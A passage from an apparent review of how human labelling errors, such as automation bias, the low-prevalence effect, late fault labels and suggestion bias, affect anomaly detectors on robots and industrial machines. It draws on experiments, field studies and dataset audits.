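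The clinicians' overall results were slightly better with suggestions, because they missed fewer of the easy terms. But they also added fewer of the labels that the software most needed to learn from, and a team that measured only the total would miss this and conclude that the suggestions had helped. Levy and colleagues warn that if the next model is trained on such notes, it may learn that the terms the software missed were not terms.

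When a robot's software draws a box around one object, the operator may overlook a second hazard in the same frame. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses a possible mechanism in medical imaging, where a wrong computer mark may lead people to end their search too early. If the robot's software then stores the rest of the frame as normal, the missed anomaly gets a normal label that looks as if the operator had validated it.

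In the first half of Levy and colleagues' study, software listed ten possible labels when a clinician highlighted a term. Participants soon learned which terms it handled badly and usually searched further for those. But when the researchers secretly removed the right label from lists where people would expect to find it, participants labelled only 53% of those terms correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups. Detectors that engineers update often may pose a similar problem, because an update can change which cases a detector gets wrong, and an operator's experience with the old version may then mislead her about the new one.

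### People who trust too much

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 1,230 participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. More sceptical participants caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers point out that people who work in AI tend to view it favourably and may therefore overlook errors when they check their own systems.

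Levy and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. One clinician accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%. In the first half of the study, the clinician who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average for their group, and the one who accepted 8% had found fewer terms than average. A robotics team therefore can't identify operators who trust the detector too much by testing how well they label images without it. The team would have to show them some suggestions it knows are wrong.

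### Showing reviewers how certain the model is

Software can also show people which suggestions need the most attention. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026). Their 120 online participants each corrected boxes that a detector had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in 15 driving scenes. Half saw plain boxes. The others saw boxes coloured on a scale from blue, for low model uncertainty about the box's position, to red, for high uncertainty.

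The researchers scored each box by its overlap with a carefully redrawn one. The detector's own boxes scored 86.9%. People raised this to 88.3% without colours and to 89.0% with them, so the colours made their improvement about half as large again. People also worked 7% faster with the colours, at about 25 seconds per image. Both gains are modest, and the evidence for the time saving is weaker. The benefit came mainly from the harder images.

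People who saw no colours mostly adjusted boxes that the model was sure about and tended to leave the uncertain ones alone. People who saw colours did the reverse, but they edited blue boxes less often than the other group, even though the instructions told them to check every box. This saves time if the blue boxes are accurate, but errors in them are more likely to go uncorrected.

An invented example shows when the cues stop helping. Suppose a detector makes 50 errors, and reviewers catch 30 of them (60%) without cues. With cues, they catch 80% of the errors marked uncertain and 40% of those marked certain. If the detector marks 40 of its errors as uncertain, reviewers catch 36. If conditions change and it marks only 15 as uncertain, they catch 26, fewer than without cues. At these catch rates, the cues help only if the detector marks more than half of its errors as uncertain.

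Before the experiment, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues adjusted their model's uncertainty estimates to match its actual errors. They expect better labels to improve the detector and its estimates, making the cues more useful with each round, but they did not retrain the detector to test this. The cues could also become less useful, because if reviewers skip an error to which the model assigns low uncertainty, retraining on it will tend to lower that uncertainty further. The researchers suggest asking reviewers to check some low-uncertainty boxes and tracking how often they correct them.

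In Levy and colleagues' study, small flags for high and low confidence made no noticeable difference, and participants said they ignored them. The coloured boxes may have worked better because the colour was on the object itself and the instructions drew attention to it.

The overlap score covered only objects the detector had already boxed, so it doesn't measure whether the colours distracted people from objects the detector had missed.

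### Rare targets are easy to miss

People also miss more anomalies when anomalies are rare, even without a machine's suggestion. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

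*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that later experiments found miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most one image in ten contained a target. Training does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common.

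A standard model explains how this can happen without people getting worse at seeing. Suppose each image gives the observer an impression of danger, measured as a number that varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for normal images and d′ for images with an anomaly. She reports an anomaly when the impression exceeds a limit k. If a share π of the images contain anomalies, the limit that gives the fewest errors in total is

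k = d′/2 + ln((1 − π)/π) / d′.

With d′ = 3 and anomalies in half the images, k is 1.5 and she misses 7% of them. If anomalies appear in only 1% of the images, k rises to about 3.0 and she misses 51%. In 10,000 images, she would make about 63 errors, 51 of them misses. If she had kept k at 1.5, she would have missed only 7 anomalies but raised about 660 false alarms.

Raising the limit is therefore sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the best limit in this example goes back to 1.5. The low-prevalence effect is a problem on robots because a miss is usually far worse than a false alarm.

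*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision threshold shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. Expertise and time limits did not clearly affect the shift. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

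The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. With rare targets, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. When people only have to classify objects and get no feedback, they sometimes shift the other way and count more things as targets. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested the role of feedback on a labelling app, where 803 people made over 300,000 judgements of skin images. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, people were more willing to report cancer when they got no feedback. Robot operators often get feedback that discourages them from reporting anomalies, since they dismiss an alarm and then see the robot carry on safely.

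### What rarity means for random checks

The low-prevalence effect depends on how common anomalies are among the images a person reviews. On the patrol robot, 15% of the alarms were true, but only about 0.1% of the images that raised no alarm showed an anomaly. The effect should therefore be strongest in random checks of these unflagged images.

Mitroff and Biggs studied targets this rare in *The ultra-rare-item effect* by analysing millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but the gap is very large.

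If an operator found only 27% of the anomalies in the random checks, the team would estimate, on average, that the detector had missed about 3 anomalies when it had missed 10. The detector's estimated miss rate would be about 3% instead of 10%. Checking more images would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be much too low.

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce missed targets, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention, so shorter sessions would be worth trying. Habit may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get used to answering "nothing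 there" and do so too quickly. An undo button might help with those slips.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that participants missed fewer cancers overall if they searched the image themselves before seeing the areas a computer had marked as suspicious. They raised no more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, few did. A robot's software could use this order in random checks by hiding the detector's result until the operator has answered.

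### Expert and non-expert labels for wind-turbine damage

In *Towards Interactive Anomaly Detection using Natural Language*, Rothon, Keizer and colleagues studied how human errors affected the detector. They used drone photographs of wind turbines, some with rust, cracks or missing paint. The detector drew boxes around possible damage, and a chat program asked people whether each box contained damage.

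The ten "experts" were students of wind power who also received a briefing with examples of damage. The ten "non-experts" were computer science students who received only basic instructions. The experts' labels agreed with the reference labels 87.5% of the time and the non-experts' 77.8%. Each group made 136 judgements, so the experts gave about 17 wrong labels and the non-experts about 30. The briefing alone might explain much of the difference, in which case robotics teams could get much of the benefit by briefing labellers who have no degree in the field.

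Both groups were very sure of their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated their confidence at 4.6 on average and the non-experts at 4.3. A team that kept only confident labels would therefore have removed few labels.

The researchers retrained the detector after every five images, choosing images on which it had low confidence. With correct labels, this method clearly outperformed random selection and needed 40% fewer images to reach the same best precision (the share of the detector's boxes that contain real damage). With human labels, the detector learned more slowly, and labelling errors eventually cancelled the advantage of selection, leaving it only about as good as one trained on correct labels for randomly chosen images. The detector trained on experts' labels had better precision than the one trained on non-experts' labels for most of the training, but both ended at similar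 levels.

The experiment probably understates how far errors can spread. The experts and non-experts labelled the same images, which the researchers had chosen in advance using a simulated user who gave correct answers. In a working system, wrong labels would also influence which images people saw next. People also judged only the boxes the detector had drawn, so they could not mark damage it had missed.

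### Errors that match the detector's own

Two operators can make the same number of mistakes but affect the next detector very differently. Suppose a detector misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images. The first operator mislabels 2% of all images at random. Only about one of her 20 mistakes falls on an image that the detector also got wrong, so she corrects the other 49 detector errors. The second operator accepts 20 of the detector's errors and labels everything else correctly. Both operators are 98% accurate, but the second leaves 40% of the detector's errors in the training data.

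The first operator's mistakes are also scattered among correctly labelled images of the same kind, which can outweigh them in training, while the second operator's are concentrated in the kinds of image the detector already gets wrong.

Over several rounds, the number of remaining errors depends largely on whether the operator accepts different errors each time. Suppose similar images return in each round and the detector learns the labels exactly. If she accepts a fresh 40% of the remaining errors each time, 50 errors fall to 20, then 8, then about 3. If the same 20 images mislead her every time, the number stays at 20. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that some wrong labels mislead many people. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, and ten clinicians accepted it.

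### Why agreement can mislead

Teams often check labels by asking a second person and measuring how often the two agree. This works poorly if both have seen the same suggestion. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 images, two operators who accept every suggestion agree 100% of the time and are 95% accurate. Two operators who work without suggestions and each make independent random errors on 5% of the images are just as accurate but agree only about 90% of the time, so a team judging by agreement would rate them lower.

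Beck and colleagues similarly criticise earlier studies that used agreement to show that pre-filled labels were good. Agreement is more informative if the second person sees neither the suggestion nor the first answer, though both people may still find the same images difficult.

A majority vote has the same weakness. If three people decide independently and each has an 82% chance of catching an error, as with the swapped digits, the majority catches it 91% of the time. If each has only a 31% chance, the majority catches it 23% of the time, which is worse than one person alone. Three operators who all misunderstand which cracks matter will outvote one who might have noticed the error. Correcting for errors that operators accepted together in a finished dataset requires other methods.

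### From office tasks to robot operators

The error rates in these experiments will not carry over directly to robots. Participants had about 50 seconds for each of Beck and colleagues' later tables, and about 10 seconds for each box on the turbine photographs. An operator whose robot is about to hit something may have only two or three seconds. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on a first suggestion when time is short. If the robot stops and waits for an answer, the operator is under less time pressure, but may still feel pressure to get it moving again.

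Most of the sessions were also short, whereas an operator may watch for a whole shift. The driving-scene study took about 20 minutes, and Beck and colleagues say their ten tables may have been too few to reveal fatigue. Participants' mistakes had no real consequences, so operators might be more careful, at least at first.

The biggest difference may be how often the machine is wrong. In Levy and colleagues' study, most suggestions were correct, which encourages people to accept them. If 85% of a robot's alarms are false, as in the patrol example, its operator learns to dismiss them, and dismissing real anomalies could become the main problem. Beck and colleagues found that three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more sceptical, but three is far fewer than the 495 false alarms in one round.

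The same operator could therefore trust the detector too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it does not. Both habits lead her to label real anomalies as normal. A team could measure each separately by replaying at normal speed recorded missions whose outcomes are known, keeping anomalies as rare as in service.

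## Evidence from robots and machines in service

Operators judge alarms between other jobs, and a wrong answer may damage a machine or stop a production line. Machines also wear out and their surroundings change over weeks, which a short experiment can't reproduce. But nobody in a factory knows the correct label for every alarm or can repeat a shift with a different update rule, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. We therefore learn more from field studies about how people label at work than about how their labels affect the next detector.

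### Judging alarms beside a grinding machine

Reich, Mansour and Van Laerhoven (2019), in *Collecting Labels for Rare Anomalies via Direct Human Feedback*, put vibration sensors on a factory grinding machine and added a screen where its operators judged alarms during production. They collected 123,942 signals over several weeks. The machine stays in one place, but its operators worked much like people who supervise a robot. One person ran it at a time, in a loud hall, with other tasks to do.

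Two programs raised alarms. The first did so when vibration exceeded a fixed limit, to catch "whirring", in which a workpiece speeds up to match the grinding wheel and flies through the machine's housing. The second, a novelty detector for subtler faults, compared the outline of each signal with an average normal outline and raised an alarm if the difference was far larger than usual.

An alarm set off a flashing light and a loud sound, and turned the signal red on the screen. The operator answered "Normal" or "Not normal" and could then choose a type of fault. If the signal looked odd because the machine was warming up or someone had changed the process on purpose, she could choose that explanation instead. Every screen also had a button marked "Don't know/skip".

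Operators could also report anomalies that had raised no alarm, which one-sided review doesn't allow. They used this and the other voluntary functions only around days with visible damage or a change of parts. Reich and colleagues take this as a sign of motivation, since operators acted when there was something to report. But nobody reported a missed anomaly on an ordinary day, so voluntary reports can't replace random checks.

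### How a detector can get used to a fault

Another button made the novelty detector relearn normal behaviour. Pressing it labelled many signals at once, because the detector treated as normal everything it recorded while relearning. If the machine is already running badly, one press can do as much harm as many wrong dismissals. The mistake will stay hidden until the machine runs properly again and the detector raises frequent false alarms.

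Between these fresh starts, the detector blended every signal it had not flagged into its average. This helps it follow harmless changes, but it can also hide slow wear. Let w be the weight of each new signal in the average, and T the distance from the average at which the alarm sounds. If a fault moves the signals away from normal by v each time, the average follows behind them, and the gap settles at

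v / w.

The alarm therefore never sounds if v is below w · T, however bad the fault becomes. Suppose w is 1% and T is 10. A fault that grows by 0.09 per signal will be 90 units from the original pattern after 1,000 signals, nine times the alarm distance, without raising an alarm. The vibration limit gives some protection because it is fixed, but it only catches faults that make the machine shake hard.

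This calculation uses invented values and leaves out random variation. Still, it shows how signals the operator never sees can make a detector drift, even if the operator gives no wrong answers.

### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Reich and colleagues did not know which alarms were correct, so they looked for indirect signs that the labels were reliable. They checked whether operators confirmed more alarms on days when an inspection had found damage, and whether they confirmed high-scoring alarms more often. They also had three people later review the alarms from 12 to 24 April without time pressure, and compared the majority answer with the live one.

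They also treated frequent agreement between the operator and the detector as a sign of reliable labels, although automation bias would produce it too.

The table shows how the later answers compared with the live ones.

| Operator's answer during production | Majority answer in the later review |
|---|---|
| Whirring | Whirring, or "don't know" when the vibration peak came at an unusual moment |
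| Damaged grinding wheel | Whirring |
| Other anomaly | Other anomaly, or normal |
| Normal, or "don't know" | Mostly one of these two, or whirring |

The operators correctly identified the damage to the grinding wheel on 16 April, because they could see that several whirring workpieces had caused it and they had to replace the wheel. All the later reviewers labelled these signals "whirring" because they saw only the curves. They recognised an anomaly but chose the wrong type. Reich and colleagues nevertheless treat the reviewers' labels as the truth because agreement among the reviewers was high.

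The last row is more worrying because some alarms that an operator had dismissed or skipped looked to the reviewers like whirring, which can wreck the machine. The operator may have wrongly dismissed these in a hurry, but she could see and hear the machine, so she may have been right in some cases. The signals alone aren't enough to tell, though a photograph of the workpiece stored with each alarm might have been.

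Labels also changed as the operators got used to the system. On the first day, they rejected an unusually large number of alarms and never answered "don't know", but later they rejected fewer and gave that answer more often. Reich and colleagues think the operators came to trust the alarms more and learned to notice subtle patterns. Because the "don't know" button was also used to skip alarms, the operators may also have been busy or tired of answering. In either case, a team that feeds dismissals straight into its detector would do well to leave out those from the first few days.

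### Clear faults and subtle ones

Operators confirmed clear faults with a familiar pattern much more readily than subtle ones. Most of the alarms they identified as whirring or wheel damage came from the vibration limit. They labelled most of the novelty detector's alarms "normal" or "don't know", and when they confirmed one, they usually chose "other anomaly".

Among the novelty detector's alarms, operators were also more likely to confirm those with higher scores. This pattern looks more consistent than it should because the analysis left out the "don't know" answers. In the later review, agreement with the detector fell sharply at the very highest scores because of signals that the operators had marked "don't know" during production. The score measures how far a signal is from normal, so a person may still be unable to tell what is wrong when the score is high.

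The display may partly explain the trouble with subtle faults. It showed only the outline of each signal, a format operators knew from other equipment, and subtle faults may be hard to see in an outline. Reich and colleagues did not compare it with another display, so its effect is untested. *Collecting Labels for Rare Anomalies via Direct Human Feedback* suggests several ideas for future work, including showing raw signals, highlighting the most unusual part, and presenting a new alarm alongside similar earlier ones. Seeing earlier alarms could help operators learn to recognise a rare fault, but it could also lead them to repeat a mistake if they had misjudged the first example.

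### Alarms that nobody answers

Operators responded to 73% of the alarms from the vibration limit. They responded to 51% of the novelty detector's alarms, or 13% if we include a burst of 177 low-scoring alarms on 23 and 24 April. Both rates are consistent with 30 responses, out of 59 alarms without the burst and 236 with it. The evidence on subtle faults therefore seems to rest on very few live labels.

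In the earlier patrol example, the operator reviewed every alarm. At the grinding machine, many alarms went unanswered, and an engineer who wants to retrain the detector has to decide how to treat them. Storing them as normal would add about 200 unchecked "normal" labels to the 30 real answers. Discarding them avoids this, but the remaining labels then come mostly from obvious faults, where labels help the detector least.

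Reich and colleagues did not retrain their detector on the labels, so their study can't show whether the labels would have made it better or worse. Companies have since worked on software that feeds experts' labels back into training. At PyConDE & PyData Berlin (2024), ZEISS described a tool that shows possible anomalies to experts in a web app and stores their verdicts. *AEGIS* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform from LG AI Research in which experts label data and request changes through a chat window, and software then builds new models from their labels. With such tools, a wrong label can reach the next detector without an engineer looking at it first.

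### Fault labels that start late and end late

Operators often label a period of time rather than a single signal. Alamir and Dion (2024) point out in *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* that such labels tend to start too late, because a person notices the fault only when its effects become visible or at the next inspection. The label then stays in place until someone repairs the machine, even though many of the readings during that time look normal. For example, a brake fault shows in the data only while the machine is braking.

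Suppose a brake fails at midnight. An operator notices at 6 a.m., and mechanics repair it 24 hours later. Software divides these 30 hours into 180 ten-minute recordings, and the machine brakes in a quarter of them.

| Period | Recordings that reveal the fault | Recordings that look normal | Operator's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 9 | 27 | Normal |
| 6 a.m. until repair | 36 | 108 | Faulty |

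A perfect detector would raise an alarm for the 45 recordings that reveal the fault. By the operator's labels, nine of these alarms would count as false, and the detector would appear to miss 108 recordings labelled as faults. Its F1 score over the 30 hours would be 0.38. A detector that raised an alarm for every recording would score 0.89.

If the team retrains on these labels, three quarters of the "faulty" examples will show ordinary operation. The nine earliest signs of the fault will be labelled normal, although they would be the most useful for early warning next time. More labels of this kind won't average out the error, because operators can't mark a fault before they know about it. A late takeover can mislabel a few seconds of data in the same way, but here the error lasts for hours.

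Alamir and Dion argue this point without measuring it, and they test their detector on two synthetic datasets. They recommend asking operators for a careful label after each alarm and using a detector that engineers can adjust one answer at a time. This would fix the recordings that look normal, but it might not fix the early alarms, because an operator who checks the brakes at 1 a.m. may find nothing wrong and dismiss a correct alarm. It would be safer to wait until the next inspection to label an early alarm.

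Ho and colleagues measured how far a human observer lagged behind their most reliable detector on the gauge-reading robot. They compared when the detector classified a recording with when the observer could tell what was happening. The detector was ahead by an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the type of case, in recordings of about ten seconds. A team that used the observer's timing as the correct answer would therefore mark the detector wrong for a good part of each recording.

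This lead comes from recorded video. When Ho and colleagues tried the system on the robot, one classification took about three minutes, mainly because the robot had to send its images to models on another computer. They warn that their fixed thresholds may stop fitting as the environment, hardware or operators' behaviour changes. Their data come from one month at two sites, too short a time to see much of this drift.

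### Five hours on a soldering line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered three cables in each electric motor on a live production line. The robot's maker, Neuromeka, ran the trial in its own factory and reported the results. The robot finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages. Two of the 324 cable operations failed.

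In both failures, the tip of the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent, and then snapped in so suddenly that the cable and the robot's hand vibrated. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, and the learned controller, which also estimates whether it has succeeded, reported success. The robot moved on, but the cable ended up only partly inserted. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

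Before the trial, the robot had the opposite problem of failing to recognise that it had finished, so the engineers added demonstrations in which the cable stayed fully inserted. Kim and colleagues do not connect these additions with the later failures, and the vibration is enough to explain them. But examples that make a detector quicker to report success could also make it do so too early, so a team should test for both errors after each correction.

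Two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 2.2% per operation. Five hours is also too short to show how the robot performs with worn tools or a new batch of cables.

### Safeguards added without retraining

Kim and colleagues then built checks for eight kinds of problem and tested them by causing each problem on purpose. The first column of figures comes from the production run and the second from these later tests.

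| Problem | How the software checks for it | Occurrence in the run | Detection rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong motor size | Size of the motor in the image | 0% | 100% |
| Foreign object or misplaced motor | General-purpose AI model | 0% | 98.3% |
| Missing or wrong cable | Comparison with stored normal images | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Lighting fault | Image brightness | 0% | 100% |
| Insertion ended too early | Repeated success check | 0.6% | 100% |
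| Insertion not completed | Time limit | 0.9% | 100% |
| Failed solder joint | Success detector, used a second time | 0% | 78% |
| Solder feeder error | Signal from the feeder | 0.3% | 100% |

The robot used the time limit during the run, and the team added the rest of the framework afterwards. None of the checks required retraining the robot's controllers. To stop the robot from ending an insertion too early, the team made the software wait until the success signal had lasted half a second. The success detector is unchanged, but its brief mistakes no longer end an insertion. A rule like this can't bring labelling errors into the next model, as new labels can, and engineers can easily remove it if it causes trouble.

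The check for missing cables resembles the library detector of Abbas and colleagues, but the team prepared its images in advance and operators do not add to them. A wrong dismissal therefore can't cause the check to classify an empty cable holder as normal. However, someone has to prepare new images when the factory changes its cables.

The solder joint check is the weakest. After soldering, the robot releases a clamp and looks at the cable again. A properly soldered cable stays fixed to the board, while a loose one drops back into its hole, so this time "fully inserted" means failure. The tests mixed normal and faulty cases, and the 78% may be the share of all cases that the software judged correctly. If half of the 60 cases were faulty and every mistake was a missed fault, the check caught only 17 of the 30 bad joints, or 57%. The 0% in the production column doesn't prove that bad joints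 are rare either, since a run of 324 joints could easily contain none at a true rate of 0.5%.

Kim and colleagues therefore keep a person in the process. An operator unloads and inspects the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Each motor takes 159 seconds, so a repeated fault could affect about five motors before the next inspection.

The factory also has test results, which are a better source of labels than an operator's impression. Workers hang a 2.5 kg weight from the soldered cables for a minute to see whether the joint holds, and they measure the electrical resistance between the cables. A team could use these results to label the robot's recordings, including those that raised no alarm. Patrols rarely have an equivalent test, because people don't put weight on a suspicious crack to check whether it matters.

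### A patrol robot designed to learn from corrections

*Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that is closer to the patrol robot of the earlier examples. It walks a fixed route through a residential estate and photographs places such as fire passages and waste areas. An AI model looks for hazards in the pictures and sends alerts to the property staff, who can correct them. The system keeps the original result and stores each correction next to it.

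After a mission, software can use this feedback to propose changes to the system's memory, its instructions or its task plans. Each proposal must pass tests on earlier cases and a set of safety rules before the robot may use it, and staff can restore the previous version. The design is sensible, but Yan and colleagues report no results for it. Their measurements cover navigation, hazard detection and alert delivery. They say the learning mechanism needs separate tests before it is allowed to make autonomous updates in production.

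The detection figures are also hard to reconcile. The system found 95% of overflowing bins and blocked fire passages, 90% of blocked lanes, 88% of standing water and 85% of damaged facilities, yet the paper gives an overall miss rate below 5%. If both figures measure the share of real hazards, the overall miss rate for these five types can't be below 5%, because the system missed at least 5% of each type. The paper doesn't report the number of hazards or who decided what counted as one.

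Tests on earlier cases, like tests on any held-out set, can block a bad update only if those cases are labelled correctly. The staff's corrections also come mostly from one-sided review.

A wrong correction could affect this robot without any retraining, because the robot looks up past events by location. If someone records that boxes in front of a fire door are normal, the robot may find that note on every later visit. The error would probably affect only that door, and a person could read the note and delete it, which is much easier than removing the influence of one label from a retrained network.

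### When a safety driver takes over

Automated cars can supply many intervention labels during testing. Engineers call it a disengagement when a safety driver takes control. In 2020, Kuhn and colleagues trained a failure predictor on past disengagements. They treated the moments before each one as signs of trouble, much as the Sirius systems do with robot arms.

Sensible drivers take over from a self-driving car early, because waiting to see whether it will really fail may cause an accident. Many disengagements are therefore precautions, and a predictor trained on them partly learns what makes drivers nervous. Suppose that drivers take over 1,000 times, and the car would have failed in 300 of those cases. The company then tells them to be less cautious, and they take over 600 times, including 280 of the 300 real failures. If every takeover is labelled a failure, the share of correct labels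 rises from 30% to 47%, though the car hasn't changed. A predictor trained on both periods would learn from labels that reflect two levels of caution.

Engineers can replay a disengagement in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done without the driver. They can then check the label against this estimate, though its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Replays also leave out cases in which the driver missed a problem and the car avoided a crash by luck.

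Companies that run warehouse or delivery robots could learn about labelling errors from their own records if they keep every alarm, the operator's answer and what happened later. To calculate an error rate over time, they would also need to check a random sample of cases without an alarm and know which version of the detector was running.

### Why wrong labels rarely appear in incident reports

When a wrong "normal" label causes a robot to miss a hazard, the detector raises no alarm, so the log looks like one from an uneventful trip. An investigator can establish that the detector missed the hazard, but to trace the miss to a label, she would have to find out which data trained that version, identify the suspicious examples, and retrain the detector without them to see whether it then raised the alarm. There may be no single label responsible if hundreds each contributed a little.

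Few investigations need to go that far, because a team can usually fix the immediate problem sooner. Kim and colleagues explain in detail how a vibrating cable caused errors in their success detector, but they don't examine which training examples made it vulnerable. They had no practical reason to, since waiting half a second solved the problem.

A lack of published cases would be weak evidence that wrong labels do no harm. Suppose that investigators recognise half of the incidents caused by wrong labels as detector failures, trace 5% of those to a label, and publish 10% of the cases they trace. Only one incident in 400 would then become public, and after 400 incidents there would still be a 37% chance that nobody had published any.

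## Audits and methods that find and undo wrong labels

A team can audit its data for wrong labels without waiting for an incident. In an audit, people relabel existing data more carefully than the first time and compare the two sets of labels. The largest audits cover public collections of photographs and documents, and much less work has examined operators' answers on working robots.

### Labelling four public datasets again

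In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four datasets that researchers use to compare object detectors. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street images taken by cameras on a car, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain images of everyday scenes. The team paid crowd workers for 5,000 hours of work.

The relabelling was split into small steps. First, three people in turn marked a point on every object of one class, each seeing the earlier points and adding any that were missing. Two people then drew or corrected a box around each marked object. Next, at least 11 people said what each box contained, so the new label also records how far they disagreed. Finally, experts removed duplicate boxes.

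To check both versions, three experts searched 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) for objects without a label.

| Dataset | Objects missing from the old labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure overstates the labelling errors, because the experts also counted objects in areas that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" and left unlabelled. About 70% of the missing boxes the audit found were in these areas.

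Wrong class names were much rarer. Experts found them on 1% to 4% of objects in the old labels, and the new labels were no better. People usually name an object correctly once they have noticed it. This gives a robot team a reason to spend more of an audit checking images without an alarm than arguing about the labels of confirmed anomalies.

Most of the missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only larger objects that annotators clearly agreed on, the number of missing boxes in COCO fell from 16,219 to 2,685. Under this stricter count, badly placed boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets, which weakens the paper's claim that missing labels are the main error everywhere.

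The careful relabelling also lost some correct labels. In COCO, 3,057 boxes appeared only in the old version, and manual reviewers accepted two thirds of them as real objects. In Pascal VOC, they accepted about 95% of such boxes. A robotics team that relabels its data should therefore compare the two versions case by case instead of overwriting the old one.

### What better labels did to the scores

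The researchers then scored existing object detectors against both versions. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a model finds more of the labelled objects and reports fewer objects that aren't in the labels.

| Model | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
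| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On COCO, each of these four models lost four or five points, and RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L, which had been less than a point apart, swapped places. The paper describes the rankings as largely stable, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from last of the four to first. It searches for whatever a text prompt names and had no special training on KITTI. The other three had trained on KITTI's old labels and had presumably learned to ignore the objects those labels left out. They scored well as long as the test labels left out the same objects.

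Part of the drop comes from the changed rule about "don't care" areas, so the drop overstates the effect of labelling mistakes alone. Still, a detector trained and tested on the same operator's labels has the same advantage.

### Hiding the suggested answer

In the last labelling step, annotators saw a suggested class for each box. To measure how much the suggestion swayed them, Penquitt and colleagues had 11 other people label random samples of the objects without it. They used 1,000 objects per dataset, with separate samples for COCO's groups of classes.

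The suggestion raised the share of votes for the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects, 7.0 for Pascal VOC, 6.1 for Cityscapes and 4.5 for COCO's animals. On KITTI, the share was 1.8 points lower with the suggestion. The bias seems to depend on how easily people can confuse the classes, such as bowls and cups. The test also shuffled objects of all classes, so nobody could fall into a rhythm of confirming one class. The differences therefore include the effect of that rhythm.

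People took about twice as long to answer without a suggestion, so the researchers did not hide the suggestions throughout. Instead, they used software to reduce the votes for the suggested class. This lowered the bias to 7.2 points on kitchen objects, but only to 5.5 points on Cityscapes. The correction adjusts averages and can't identify the people who would have answered differently without the suggestion.

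A robot's alarm itself suggests to the labeller that something is wrong. A team could measure this influence by mixing a sample of the images that raised alarms with ordinary images, removing all marks and scores, and asking labellers to judge each one.

### How closely two careful people agree

Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026), in *RoboVAD*, recorded a robot arm that stacked cubes, poured rice and did other table-top tasks, and marked every frame in which something went wrong. Two of them labelled the same 50 runs independently. They report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

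κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when anomalies are rare. In the whole dataset, 5.6% of frames show an anomaly. Two people who each marked 5.6% of frames at random would agree on 89% of them, because they would both leave most frames unmarked.

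The two researchers reached a kappa of 1.00 on whether a run contained an anomaly, 0.79 on which frames showed it, and 0.71 on its category. If the 50 runs resemble the rest, a kappa of 0.79 means they agreed on almost 98% of frames, but both marked only about two thirds of the frames that at least one of them marked.

This disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because the anomalies last only 22 frames on average, or about three quarters of a second. If one person marks the start and end of each anomaly 4 or 5 frames (about 0.15 seconds) later than the other, the overlap falls to two thirds, which could explain the whole gap. More training for the annotators would probably not remove it, because a slipping cube doesn't have an exact first frame of failure. By comparison, intervention labels can easily be off by seconds.

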